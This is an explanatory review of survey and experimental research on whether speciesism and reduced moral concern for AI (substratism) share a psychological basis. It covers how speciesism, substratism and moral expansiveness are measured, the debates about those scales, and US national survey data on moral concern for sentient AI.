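# Speciesism and moral concern for AI: what surveys and experiments show about a shared psychological basis

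## The question: do the same people exclude animals and AI, and for the same reasons?

Most people give less moral weight to animals than to humans, and less still to artificial intelligences (AIs). In the 1970s philosophers began to call the bias against animals speciesism, by analogy with racism and sexism. Psychologists later built questionnaires to measure it, and since about 2021 a small group of researchers has studied whether people have a comparable bias against machines. Much of that work comes from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York, and from Ali Ladak, Janet Pauketat, Jacy Reese Anthis and Matti Wilks. Their surveys and experiments offer evidence on whether the people who disregard animals also disregard AIs, and on the reasons for each attitude.

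### The main terms

Moral concern, or moral consideration, means treating a being's interests as mattering for their own sake. A parent who stops a child from kicking a robot dog shows moral concern for it if they worry that the kick might hurt it, but not if they only worry that the toy was expensive. Many researchers think a being can have interests only if it is sentient, meaning that it can have positive and negative experiences such as pleasure and suffering.

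Speciesism is giving a being less moral weight because of its species, and antispeciesism is rejecting this. For example, a person might report a neighbour for keeping a dog in a narrow crate but buy pork from pigs kept in one, while accepting that pigs and dogs have similar minds. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the term, applied it to cases where the interests at stake are equal, such as when a horse and a human are in the same amount of pain. In *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism* (2026), Piazza complained that psychologists have drifted from this meaning and mostly ask whether people approve of particular uses of animals. But someone who approves of circuses because they believe elephants enjoy performing may be mistaken about elephants without being biased against them. *Where Human–Animal Psychology Is Going Next* (Dhont, Hopwood and Alleyne, 2026) reports a related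 worry that researchers treat several distinct attitudes as one because they share a name.

Substratism is giving an AI less moral weight because it is made of non-biological material. For example, a filmgoer might agree that an android on screen is suffering but see nothing wrong with switching it off, because it is only metal and silicon. Definitions of substratism also vary. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a report on a US survey, describes it as the idea that AIs fundamentally count less than humans and other biological intelligences, which leaves open why they count less.

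The moral circle is the boundary around the beings to whom a person gives moral consideration. For many people, it includes relatives, strangers and pet cats, but not wasps. Moral expansiveness is how wide the circle is, and researchers measure it by asking people where in the circle they would place each being on a list. One person may feel obligations only to people in their own country, while another also feels them toward foreigners, chimpanzees and coral reefs.

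Mind attribution is how much mental capacity a person believes another being has. Its two main dimensions are experience (the capacity to feel) and agency (the capacity to plan and act). The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may say that it is working out a route around the sofa, which attributes some agency to it, but assume that it feels nothing when it hits a table leg. The same owner would probably say that a dog can feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) summarises research in which people typically attribute moderate agency and little experience to AIs.

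### Why researchers expected a link

The expectation came from research on prejudice among humans. People who are prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others, which psychologists call generalized prejudice. In factor analyses, which look for a few underlying scores behind many answers, one common factor accounts for 50 to 60 percent of the variance in different forms of prejudice.

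Speciesism appears to cluster with other prejudices. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018), in *The Moral Standing of Animals*, found that Americans with more speciesist attitudes also scored higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. Dhont, Hodson and Leite (2016), in *Common ideological roots of speciesism and generalized ethnic prejudice*, traced both bias against animals and bias against human outgroups to a desire for group dominance. Most of the early evidence came from English-speaking countries, often from students or online panels. Jaeger (2024), in *Prejudice Across Species Lines*, used a survey of 56,759 people in 46 European countries and again found a positive association. However, the study measured speciesism only by agreement that humans "were meant to rule over nature", a statement that does not mention animals.

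Researchers extended this reasoning to machines by analogy because they had little evidence. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) collected 294 academic items on whether artificial entities deserve moral consideration. Most were works of philosophy, law or engineering, and only a few psychological studies had asked what ordinary people think. Harris and Anthis listed the relation between these attitudes and human-animal interactions among the questions still to study. *Psychological Perspectives Relevant to Artificial Sentience* (Pauketat, 2021) described substratism as the product of a psychological process similar to speciesism. Social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, underpins speciesism and contributes to moral exclusion, so Pauketat thought substratism would probably contribute to the exclusion of artificial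 entities in a similar way.

Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, gave two reasons to expect the principles of human-animal relations to apply to AI as well. People already apply many human social rules to computers, and legal scholars and philosophers had noticed similarities between how societies treat animals and how they seem likely to treat robots. Ladak, Wilks and Anthis (2023), in *Extending Perspective Taking to Non-Human Animals and Artificial Entities*, added findings from robot experiments. For example, people discriminate less against a robot presented as a member of their own group, and contact with robots can make people more willing to interact with them again, much as contact between human groups can reduce prejudice.

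These parallels made the hypothesis reasonable, but they are weak evidence for it. Experiments about robots and pigs can both resemble experiments about human outgroups without the same people being biased against all three. To find out whether the same people are biased against animals and AIs, researchers have to ask each participant about both.

### A correlation and a common cause

Asking the same people about both shows whether the two attitudes correlate, but not whether they share a psychological cause, because several explanations would produce the same correlation. A trait such as social dominance orientation might lower concern for both animals and AIs. Concern for animals might also lead to concern for AIs. For example, a person who became vegan because suffering seemed to matter in any kind of body may apply the same thought to a machine. Or both attitudes might be related to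 something not specific to either, such as age, politics or a tendency to agree with questionnaire statements. Jaeger checked some of these possibilities in the European data and found that the association remained after controlling for gender, education, religiosity, political orientation and other factors.

A common cause can exist without any correlation, because a correlation reflects only differences between people. Suppose nearly everyone believed, equally firmly, that neither chickens nor chatbots feel very much. That belief could be the whole reason both rank below humans, but it would not help predict who cares more about chatbots, because people wouldn't differ in that belief. Surveys are therefore good at explaining why one person cares more than another. To explain why the average person ranks animals and AIs below humans, researchers need experiments that change something about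 the being, or what participants believe about it, and then measure whether concern changes.

Whether the causes are shared matters for efforts to reduce prejudice. Jaeger points out that if prejudice against humans and prejudice against animals share causes, methods that reduce one may also reduce the other. The same holds for prejudice against animals and against AIs, but a correlation without a common cause would give no reason to expect this.

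### How to read the numbers

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, both scores rise together exactly along a line, and at −1, one falls as the other rises. At 0, a straight line is no help in predicting one score from the other. Correlations can be read in standard deviations, which measure how far people typically are from the average. In Caviola and colleagues' first sample, 1,108 Americans averaged 3.64 on a speciesism scale from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.25, so a person one standard deviation above average scored about 4.9. In a later sample of 242 people, the correlation between speciesism and racism was .32. The best straight-line prediction is therefore that people one standard deviation above average in speciesism are about a third of a standard deviation above average in racism. Psychologists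 conventionally treat .10 as small, .30 as medium and .50 as large.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance explained. The correlation of .32 between speciesism and racism scores means that speciesism scores explain about 10 percent of the variance in racism scores. The other 90 percent reflects other factors, including measurement error, so the tendency is real but has many exceptions. "Explain" here refers to prediction and doesn't imply causation.

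Caviola and colleagues tested whether social dominance orientation could explain why speciesism correlates with racism and sexism. They used partial correlation, which amounts to predicting each prejudice from dominance and then correlating the prediction errors. The correlation between speciesism and racism fell from .32 to .01, while the one between speciesism and sexism fell only from .41 to .20. Dominance could therefore account for practically all of the link with racism and for part of the link with sexism.

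A standardized regression coefficient, usually written β, serves a similar purpose when there are several predictors. It is the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others in the model stay the same. With a single predictor it equals the correlation. With two predictors, A and B, and an outcome Y, the coefficient for A is

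β_A = (r_AY − r_AB × r_BY) / (1 − r_AB²)

In an invented example, concern for animals (A) correlates at .30 with concern for AIs (Y), and moral expansiveness (B) correlates at .60 with concern for animals and at .50 with concern for AIs. Since .60 × .50 is .30, the numerator is zero and so is the coefficient. Among people with equally wide moral circles, those who care more about animals care no more about AIs. We would expect this result if moral expansiveness were the only link between the two attitudes. If the correlation between them were .46 instead, the coefficient would be .25, and moral expansiveness would not fully explain the link. The coefficient depends on what else is in the model, so two studies can report different values for the same pair of attitudes without contradicting each other.

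A correlation's statistical significance is different from its size. A correlation is significant if one at least as large would seldom turn up by chance when there is no association. The usual 5 percent threshold requires a correlation of about .13 with 242 participants but only about .01 with 56,759, so in very large surveys a significant correlation may still be too small to matter.

### Five candidate explanations

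One possible explanation is a general preference for hierarchy or prejudice. People who like to see some groups above others may regard animals and machines as two more groups that belong at the bottom. If so, speciesism and substratism should correlate with each other and with racism, sexism and social dominance orientation, and the correlation between speciesism and substratism should shrink toward zero once researchers control for social dominance orientation. Pauketat and Anthis accordingly expected people high in social dominance orientation to give AIs less moral consideration. It would count against this explanation if prejudice against human groups were unrelated to attitudes to AI.

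Another possible explanation is the width of a person's moral circle. Some people may readily extend concern to any distant being and others to hardly any, without hostility or a preference for hierarchy being involved. If so, concern for AIs should correlate with concern for foreigners, trees and coral reefs as strongly as with concern for animals, and controlling for moral expansiveness should remove most of the correlation between concern for animals and concern for AIs. This test risks being circular, because measures of moral expansiveness usually include some animals and so partly measure the same concern they are used to explain.

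Denial of mind would work differently, through beliefs about what the being can feel. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes inclusion in the moral circle as closely tied to mind attribution. If so, people should show more concern for beings to which they attribute more experience, and the gap in concern between humans and others should close when participants accept that the minds are equal. Excluding animals need not correlate with excluding AI, because people may doubt the two kinds of mind for different reasons. Caviola and colleagues cite experiments in which people played down the minds of animals when they had recently eaten meat or expected to eat it soon, a motive that doesn't apply to chatbots. With machines, the material seems to raise the doubt. In six experiments, *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) found that people treated robots differently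 from humans even when the two were indistinguishable, and attributed this to a belief that silicon cannot support consciousness. People who reason this way are using the material as evidence about the mind, so they are not substratist in the strict sense.

The main alternative to this account is that people favour their own kind, which predicts that a gap in moral concern will remain even when minds are equal. Caviola and colleagues argue for this explanation in the case of animals by noting that most people would value a human with very severe mental disabilities above a chimpanzee, even when they know that the chimpanzee has greater cognitive abilities. For AI, the equivalent test is the digital human, an imagined computer simulation of a person with the same mental capacities as a biological human. If people still put the biological human first, doubt about minds cannot be the full explanation,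 provided that they really believed the description. The two biases should go together if people see the human species as their own kind, because chimpanzees and AIs both fall outside it. But someone who counts all living things as their kind might defend animals warmly while giving machines no moral concern.

The last possibility is that attitudes to AI depend mostly on attitudes to technology. People's responses to AIs may reflect how much they enjoy gadgets and science fiction, or how much they fear for their jobs and for humans' special status. Pauketat and Anthis expected a sense of threat to lower moral consideration, but made no prediction for enjoyment of technology, because people who enjoy it may still think of an AI as a tool. If this explanation is right, these attitudes should predict concern for AIs well, and speciesism should predict it poorly or not at all once they are in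 the same model. A small coefficient for speciesism beside large ones for technology attitudes would suggest that concern for AIs shares some basis with concern for animals but depends more on factors specific to machines.

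## How speciesism, substratism and moral expansiveness are measured

Researchers measure speciesism and substratism by asking people how much they agree with a few statements, and moral expansiveness by asking them to sort a list of beings into circles of moral concern. The statements about AI are mostly statements about animals with a word or two changed. The similar wording makes the scores easy to compare, but could also make them correlate for reasons unrelated to moral concern.

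### The Speciesism Scale

The most widely used measure of speciesism is the Speciesism Scale by Caviola and colleagues. Participants rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and researchers average the ratings.

| Topic | Statement |
|---|---|
| Unequal weight | "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." |
| Unlimited use | "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to." |
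| Circuses | "It is morally acceptable to keep animals in circuses for human entertainment." |
| Trade | "It is morally acceptable to trade animals like possessions." |
| Legal rights | Chimpanzees should have basic legal rights, such as a right to life (reversed) |
| Experiments | Medical experiments on animals are acceptable even where we would not perform them on any human |

Agreeing that chimpanzees should have rights is an antispeciesist answer, so researchers reverse that rating, turning a 7 into a 1 and a 6 into a 2. If someone answers 5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 5, in the order of the table, the 6 becomes a 2. Their ratings then total 21 and average 3.5, slightly below the American average of 3.64.

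Caviola and colleagues wrote a new scale partly because older questionnaires mixed values with facts. One included the statement that most cosmetics research on animals is unnecessary and invalid. People who think the research is good science but morally wrong cannot answer that accurately. Another difficulty is that antispeciesists disagree about ethics. Some would accept a harmful experiment on animals if it saved enough lives, because they would accept it on humans too, while others would reject both. The new scale's statement about experiments avoids this problem by describing experiments that we would refuse to perform on humans.

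Caviola and colleagues began with 27 statements, after taking advice from Singer, the philosopher Oscar Horta and the legal scholar Steven Wise. When 1,108 Americans rated them, a factor analysis separated general speciesism from views on vegetarianism, such as whether eating fish is wrong. The two factors correlated at only −.35, so many people who objected to other uses of animals did not object to eating them. The researchers dropped the statements about vegetarianism, so none of the six remaining items mentions food, the most common use of animals.

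The researchers first tried a ten-item version, but a model with a single underlying attitude fitted the answers poorly. Its comparative fit index, on which 1 is a perfect fit, was .88, below their threshold of .93. The poor fit came from pairs of statements on the same theme. For example, people's answers about circuses and about hunting for sport, both forms of entertainment, were more alike than their general speciesism could explain. After they removed one statement from each of four such pairs, the index rose to .98, and it stayed at .98 or above in two new samples.

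The six answers also agree reasonably well with each other. Psychologists usually express this with Cronbach's alpha, which for *k* items with an average correlation of *r̄* is approximately

α = *k* × *r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r̄*)

Alpha was .81 in the first sample, which implies an average correlation of about .42 between items. Scores were also stable over four weeks, correlating at .88 among the 333 people who completed the scale twice.

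To test whether the scale predicts decisions, Caviola and colleagues asked 140 Americans to divide 100 points between pairs of charities, and then donated $100 in the proportions the participants chose. On average, participants gave 68 points to helping humans and 32 to animals, and 69 to dogs and 31 to pigs. They also gave 72 points to humans with severe mental disabilities and 28 to chimpanzees, although they rated the chimpanzees as more intelligent and at least as capable of suffering. Speciesism scores predicted all three divisions, even after the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation, empathy and beliefs about each group's intelligence and suffering.

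In another study, 99 students at a British university chose between reviewing leaflets for a chimpanzee rights group and for homeless shelters. Those who chose the chimpanzee group averaged 2.73 on the scale, compared with 3.31 for those who chose the shelters. This is weaker evidence because the students had just completed the scale and, as Caviola and colleagues acknowledge, may have wanted to act consistently with their answers.

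### The early substratism scales

Ladak and colleagues adapted the scale for an experiment on attitudes to AI by replacing "animals" with "artificial beings". One statement became "Morally, artificial beings always count for less than humans." The new scale kept the seven-point format and the single reversed item. Ladak and colleagues did not repeat the process used to select the original statements. Researchers did this for AI only later, when they developed the eight-item scale in *Substratism* (2026).

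Alpha was .92 among the 273 Americans in that experiment and .89 in the survey by Pauketat and Anthis. These values imply average correlations between items of about .66 and .57, higher than the .42 for animals. People may have a more unified attitude to artificial beings than to animals. Or they may never have thought about trading or experimenting on artificial beings, and so give much the same answer to every statement that mentions them.

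In the experiment by Ladak and colleagues, people who scored higher on substratism tended to show less moral concern for "emulations", imagined AIs made by scanning human brains (r = −.67). In a companion experiment, speciesism correlated almost as strongly with lower concern for farmed pigs (r = −.62). People agreed more with the statements about artificial beings, averaging about 4.1 for substratism and 3.0 for speciesism. But this comparison is rough, because one group had just read about a pig's life on a farm and the other about an emulation's life in a factory. Different people completed the two scales, so the experiments cannot show whether speciesism and substratism correlate.

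A more serious problem is that participants may imagine different things when they read "artificial beings". Pauketat and Anthis told their participants that the term covered robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems, whether they exist now or only in the future. One participant may have pictured a route planner and another a digital human. The definition also doesn't specify that these beings can feel. People who think they feel nothing can agree that they matter less morally without any bias against silicon. People also doubt that animals can feel, but less often. In the donation study, participants rated animals' capacity to suffer at 84 out of 100, compared with 97 for humans.

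National surveys use a shorter version of the six-item scale. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), which polled 1,232 American adults, kept only the statements on unequal weight and unlimited use. Two items give a less reliable score than six. If these two correlate about as strongly as the six did on average, alpha would be between .73 and .79. The short version also has no reversed item. The Sentience Institute's 2023 survey used the same method, with one minor wording change.

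The AIMS survey measures concern for animals by how much participants agree that animals "deserve to be included in the moral circle" and that their welfare is among the most important social issues in the world. Participants also rate matching statements about AIs and the environment. The survey does not include the Speciesism Scale. Its moral circle statement about AIs explicitly refers to sentient ones, whereas the substratism items refer only to artificial beings. A person can therefore score high on both substratism and concern for sentient AI without contradiction.

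Participants in the AIMS survey could also answer "no opinion", which Pauketat and colleagues scored as 4, the midpoint. Participants chose this answer about 4 percent of the time for the animal statements and 17 percent of the time for the statements on the treatment of sentient AIs. Many middling scores for AI therefore come from people who have no opinion rather than a moderate one.

### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

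The Moral Expansiveness Scale measures concern across a much wider range of beings. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, listed 30 entities and asked participants to place each in one of four zones:

- **Inner circle (3 points):** the highest moral concern, with a personal responsibility for how the entity is treated.
- **Outer circle (2 points):** moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation.
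- **Fringes (1 point):** minimal concern and no obligation.
- **Outside (0 points):** no concern, because feeling any would be extreme or nonsensical.

The descriptions mention obligation because Crimston and colleagues think that moral concern should include some willingness to make sacrifices. Total scores range from 0 to 90. The table below shows an invented respondent's scores and the averages for the 117 Americans in the first study.

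| Entities | Respondent's placements | Points (of 9) | Sample average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family member, close friend, partner | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | 8.90 |
| American citizen, neighbour, co-worker | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 6.40 |
| US president, soldier, charity worker | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 5.39 |
| Gay person, mentally disabled person, refugee | 2, 3, 2 | 7 | 5.35 |
| Foreigner, political opponent, person of another religion | 2, 1, 2 | 5 | 4.52 |
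| Chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 3.85 |
| Coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3.53 |
| Chicken, fish, bee | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.64 |
| Redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 2.52 |
| Murderer, terrorist, child molester | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| **Total (of 90)** | | **43** | **44.21** |

The respondent's total is close to average, but it doesn't show that they care more than most people about refugees and chimpanzees and less about plants. The total also combines how many beings a person cares about with how much they care about each. Someone who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and 15 outside scores 45, and so does someone who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes. The first person cares deeply about half the list and not at all about the rest, while the second has some concern for everything on it.

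The full moral expansiveness scale had high internal consistency (alpha = .92), and scores predicted costly help to others beyond existing measures of moral values and empathy. Nearly everyone gives family and friends the maximum, so those ratings do little to distinguish one respondent from another. Using the scale to explain concern for animals is partly circular because six of its 30 entities are animals. Points given to chimpanzees, dolphins and cows correlated at .78 with the total score, more strongly than points for any other category.

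The version for AI research has the same problem with machines. Pauketat and Anthis shortened the list to 12 entities and adapted it to include AIs, so it has entries such as "robots" as well as "charity worker". Totals run from 0 to 36, and alpha was .80. If two people give the same answers except that one puts robots in the inner circle and the other puts them outside, their totals differ by 3 points. Including AIs makes sense for Pauketat and Anthis, who used the total as one of several outcomes. Researchers who want to use moral expansiveness to explain why concern for animals goes with concern for AI would do better to leave both animals and AIs out of the total.

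### The 2026 dispute over the Speciesism Scale

In 2026 psychologists debated whether the Speciesism Scale measures speciesism. In *Rethinking the Measurement of Speciesism*, Schenk, Agranov and colleagues (2026) observed that the word covers several attitudes. Studies differ in which animals they include, whether they compare animals with humans or with each other, and whether they measure the worth people assign to animals or people's support for harmful practices. The worth people assign to animals can differ from the practices they support, since many people care about animals but eat them, and others rank humans above animals but still oppose exploiting them.

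Schenk and colleagues therefore suggest a broader measure that would cover many species and assess both moral worth and support for harmful practices. They would also ask about principles, such as whether it is wrong to let animals suffer for human gain, instead of practices such as laboratory research, so that factual beliefs don't affect the answers. They are wary of dilemmas in which participants must save either a human or an animal, because every answer favours one species.

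Piazza replied that psychologists should return to Singer's sense of "speciesism". He argues that only one of the Speciesism Scale's six statements, that animals always count for less, comes close to measuring unequal weight for equal interests, and that the other five measure approval of using animals. He cites a Spanish study in which scores on the scale correlated so strongly with support for animal use that the two measures could not be told apart. His main worry is that researchers cannot test whether speciesism leads people to support animal exploitation if they measure speciesism by asking about that support.

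Piazza's count is somewhat harsh. People who agree with the statement about experiments accept for animals what they would refuse for humans, which is at least a double standard. The donation study also suggests that the scale measures more than approval of using animals, since scores predicted preferences between dogs and pigs, and between disabled humans and chimpanzees, that none of its items mentions. But a scale can predict whether people give species unequal weight without measuring this cleanly, and Piazza's criticism seems right on that point. His suggestions solve only part of the problem. One is to ask whether killing whales for food is more wrong than killing sharks, but someone who agrees may believe that whales suffer more. To test Singer's principle, researchers would have to tell people that the suffering is equal.

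The early substratism scale has the same problem because its items are copied from the speciesism scale. A vegan who uses a chatbot all day and is convinced that it feels nothing would score low on speciesism and might score high on substratism without being biased against animals or AIs.

On Piazza's view, then, a correlation between the two scales would mostly show whether people who approve of using animals also approve of using machines. An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that approval of use correlates at .50 between animals and AI, but that unequal weight does not correlate between them at all. Within each scale, approval and unequal weight correlate at .50, and neither attitude to animals is related to the other attitude to AI. If we count approval five times and unequal weight once, and ignore measurement error, the totals correlate at

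(25 × .50) / (25 + 1 + 2 × 5 × .50) = 12.5 / 31 ≈ .40

Researchers would report a medium correlation between speciesism and substratism, even though the two were unrelated in Singer's sense. They could also make the opposite error. If unequal weight for animals correlates at .50 with unequal weight for AI, but approval of using animals does not correlate with approval of using AI, the numerator falls to .50 and the totals correlate at only .02.

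If Schenk and colleagues are right, there is no single correlation to find. Researchers would report one correlation for moral worth and another for support for harmful practices. In the invented example, they would find both correlations, .50 and zero. They might also find that attitudes to pets correlate with attitudes to companion robots, and attitudes to farm animals with attitudes to factory robots. The two sides disagree about which attitudes to call speciesism, but researchers comparing animals with AI can follow the advice of both by measuring unequal weight and approval of use separately and labeling each clearly.

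### Why near-identical wording can raise the correlation

Even if every item measured the right attitude, copying wording from one scale to the other could create a correlation between their scores. Some people tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which is called acquiescence. Suppose this raises each of a person's answers by one point. On a six-item scale with one reversed item, five item scores rise and one falls, so the average rises by two-thirds of a point. The average would rise by a full point on the two-item substratism measure and would not change on a scale with equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. If acquiescence accounts for 20 percent of the variance in both speciesism and substratism scores, they will correlate at .20 even when the attitudes themselves are unrelated. In a survey the size of AIMS, that correlation would easily be statistically significant.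 Pauketat and colleagues mention acquiescence as a possible influence on their results.

Matched items share wording as well as direction. The statements that animals and that artificial beings "always count for less than humans" have nearly all their words in common. Even statements that shared only a topic drew such similar answers that Caviola and colleagues had to drop four of them. A cautious person who dislikes the word "always" will tend to disagree with both matched statements, and so may someone who finds it distasteful to rank beings at all. Participants who recognise the sentence from a few pages earlier may repeat their answer to seem consistent, although some might instead exaggerate the difference between a dog and a robot.

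The phrase "than humans" is harder to classify. People who hold humans in especially high regard can agree with both statements without any particular view of animals or machines. That high regard would be a real common basis for the two attitudes, as we would expect if people favour their own kind. But we cannot tell from the scores whether people agree for this reason or because hostility to animals goes together with hostility to AI.

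The Moral Expansiveness Scale does not repeat the same sentences, but respondents still rate every entity in the same format. Some people put many entities in the inner circle and others reserve it for their families, and this habit affects where they place both cows and robots.

Researchers can reduce these problems by balancing ordinary and reversed items, measuring the two attitudes on different days, or wording the questions about animals and AI differently. Their statistical models can also allow for extra similarity between matched items. The AIMS survey offers a simpler check because it repeats the same sentences for the environment. Shared wording should raise the correlation between concern for AI and concern for the environment about as much as it raises the correlation between concern for AI and concern for animals. If the correlation with concern for animals is clearly higher,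 wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

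## National surveys: people who care more about animals also report more concern for sentient AI

In the AIMS surveys, which the Sentience Institute began in 2021, American adults answered questions about both animals and AIs. People who showed more concern for animals also tended to show more concern for sentient AIs. But among people with an opinion, about nine in ten thought that animals belong in the moral circle, while only about half thought that sentient AIs do.

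### The samples

For the 2021 wave, Pauketat and colleagues hired the polling company Ipsos to recruit adults under quotas for age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. They weighted the answers to match the census more closely, so respondents from under-represented groups counted for more. Weighting made the estimates less precise. The 1,232 respondents had an effective sample size of 942, meaning the estimates were about as precise as those from a random sample of that size.

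| Wave | Adults | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| April–May 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports a mid-2023 survey that supplemented these waves and was mostly about the risks and regulation of AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares the 2024 wave with answers from 1,510 people on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit study participants.

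OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2021 and 2023 waves, but Pauketat and colleagues found significant changes in only nine of 93 comparisons between the two years. In 2023, Americans felt more threatened by AIs, attributed more mental capacity to them and had seen more stories and news about them. Agreement that sentient AIs belong in the moral circle fell slightly, but not significantly. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), which covers 3,500 respondents including those in the supplementary survey, reports that moral concern for the well-being of AIs rose significantly.

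### The gap in average concern

In 2021, 48.25 percent of people with an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle. In 2023, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, 90.8 percent agreed that animals deserve to be included, and 87.2 percent said the same of the environment. These percentages exclude everyone who answered "no opinion", which was a much more common answer for AIs. If people chose it for the moral circle statement as often as they did, on average, for the statements on the treatment of AIs, about 40 percent of all respondents agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be included.

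The share of people who appear to exclude AIs also depends on the statement they are given. In the same wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that 75 percent of people agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect, and 82 percent that they deserve protection from people who enjoy inflicting pain on them, but only 37 percent supported legal rights. The survey did not define the specialist term "moral circle", and the researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood it. The statement about animals used the same term, so confusion would explain the gap between animals and AIs only if respondents thought that moral circles were for living things.

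Pauketat and colleagues measured the size of the gap with generalized eta squared, which here is the share of all the variation in ratings that comes from which target the statement named. A value of .24 means that 24 percent of the variation comes from differences between the average ratings for AIs, animals and the environment. The rest comes from differences between people rating the same target.

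| Comparison | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion in the moral circle: sentient AIs, animals, environment | .240 | .254 |
| Welfare as a top social issue: AIs, animals, environment | .335 | .294 |
| Moral concern for 11 kinds of AI | .047 | .053 |

These values are easier to picture as standard deviations. Suppose that animals and the environment have the same average, that AIs fall *D* standard deviations below it, and that ratings of all three are equally spread out. Then

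η² = (2*D*²/9) / (2*D*²/9 + 1)

and a value of .24 corresponds to a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. For welfare in 2021 the gap would be about 1.5. The welfare statement refers to "robots/AIs" without the word "sentient", which may be one reason why the gap there is larger. Differences among kinds of AI were much smaller, although people did distinguish between them. In 2021 exact digital copies of human brains received an average concern of 3.33, compared with 2.46 for video game characters.

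The gap is even more striking because the survey defined sentient AIs as able to have experiences such as happiness and suffering, but included no such statement about animals. Respondents may not have taken the definition seriously, however. In the 2024 wave, Pauketat and colleagues found that 25 percent of people thought sentient AIs could never exist, so these people were giving opinions about something they considered impossible. Another 40 percent were unsure.

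### Why a large gap can coexist with a positive correlation

The gap between concern for animals and concern for AIs is a difference in average ratings, while a correlation depends on whether people who are above average on one rating also tend to be above average on the other. The table below shows five invented respondents who rate their concern for animals and for AIs from 1 to 7. The last two columns contain the same five AI ratings in different orders.

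| Respondent | Animals | AIs, version A | AIs, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ellen | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| **Average** | **6** | **3** | **3** |
| **Correlation with animals** | | **.41** | **−.41** |

In both versions, the average for AIs is three points below the average for animals. But people who care more about animals tend to care more about AIs in version A and less about them in version B. If everyone in version A raised their AI rating by two points, the gap would shrink to one point and the correlation would still be .41. Generalized eta squared also doesn't depend on which animal and AI ratings came from the same person, so the values above would be the same even if concern for animals and concern for AIs were unrelated.

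In the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, Pauketat and colleagues found positive correlations between moral consideration of animals, the environment and sentient AIs. These correlations aren't necessarily strong, since a correlation of about .06 is statistically significant with an effective sample size of 942. Pauketat and colleagues also cite Schäfer and Schwarz's analysis of preregistered studies, which suggests treating .16 as a medium correlation and .41 as a large one, instead of the conventional .30 and .50.

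Because most people express moral concern for animals, the correlation between concern for animals and concern for sentient AIs can only be so high. Suppose that in a single sample 90.8 percent of people included animals, 48.25 percent included sentient AIs, and everyone who included AIs also included animals. Even with this maximum overlap, the correlation between the two yes-or-no answers would be only .31, because more than 42 percent of the sample would include animals but not AIs. The indices that Pauketat and colleagues correlated capture more variation, because they use seven-point ratings and more than one statement. Even so, the correlation mostly reflects differences in how strongly people agree that animals matter, since so few people deny it.

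These correlations are weak evidence about speciesism, because people can agree that animals deserve to be in the moral circle and still believe that they count for much less than humans. In the 2024 wave, 90 percent of respondents described themselves as meat-eaters. If the share who include animals was about the same as in 2023, then at least eight in ten Americans both include animals in the moral circle and eat them. Someone who gives animals a 7 on the AIMS statements could score high or low on the Speciesism Scale, so a correlation between concern for animals and concern for AIs doesn't establish one between speciesism and substratism.

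### Could the questionnaire have produced the correlation?

Respondents may have merely been agreeing with everything or trying to look kind. Pauketat and colleagues reply that people also agreed with unsympathetic statements. For example, 80 percent said that AIs should be subservient to humans. This is a good answer to the worry about looking kind, but it doesn't address the worry that respondents agreed with everything, since people who do that would also agree with the unsympathetic statements.

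Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with survey statements regardless of their content, is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Pauketat and colleagues measured caution about AI by asking whether people supported global bans on developing sentient AIs, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. Habitual agreement should raise both support for these bans and sympathy for sentient AIs, but caution did not correlate with the moral consideration of sentient AIs. Either the habit was weak, or cautious people were less sympathetic and the two effects cancelled out. The survey also included questions that did not ask for agreement, such as how much moral concern people should show for cleaning robots or AI personal assistants. The researchers report that their indices of moral consideration, which include the answers to these questions, correlated positively with each other, although some people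 may choose high numbers on any scale.

The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. Respondents answered dozens of questions about AIs before they reached the statements about animals and the environment, which appeared together in one block. Those who had just said that sentient AIs deserve respect might have felt some pressure to be at least as generous to animals. The shared block might also have made ratings of animals and the environment more similar to each other than to ratings of AIs.

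By contrast, scoring "no opinion" as the midpoint probably makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Suppose concern for animals and concern for AIs correlate at .30 among people who have an opinion about AIs. If the other 17 percent of the sample receive a 4 for AIs regardless of their view of animals, and 4 is also the average AI rating, the correlation falls to about .27. Pauketat and colleagues considered leaving these people out, but judged that this would lose data and could bias the results if people without opinions differed from the rest.

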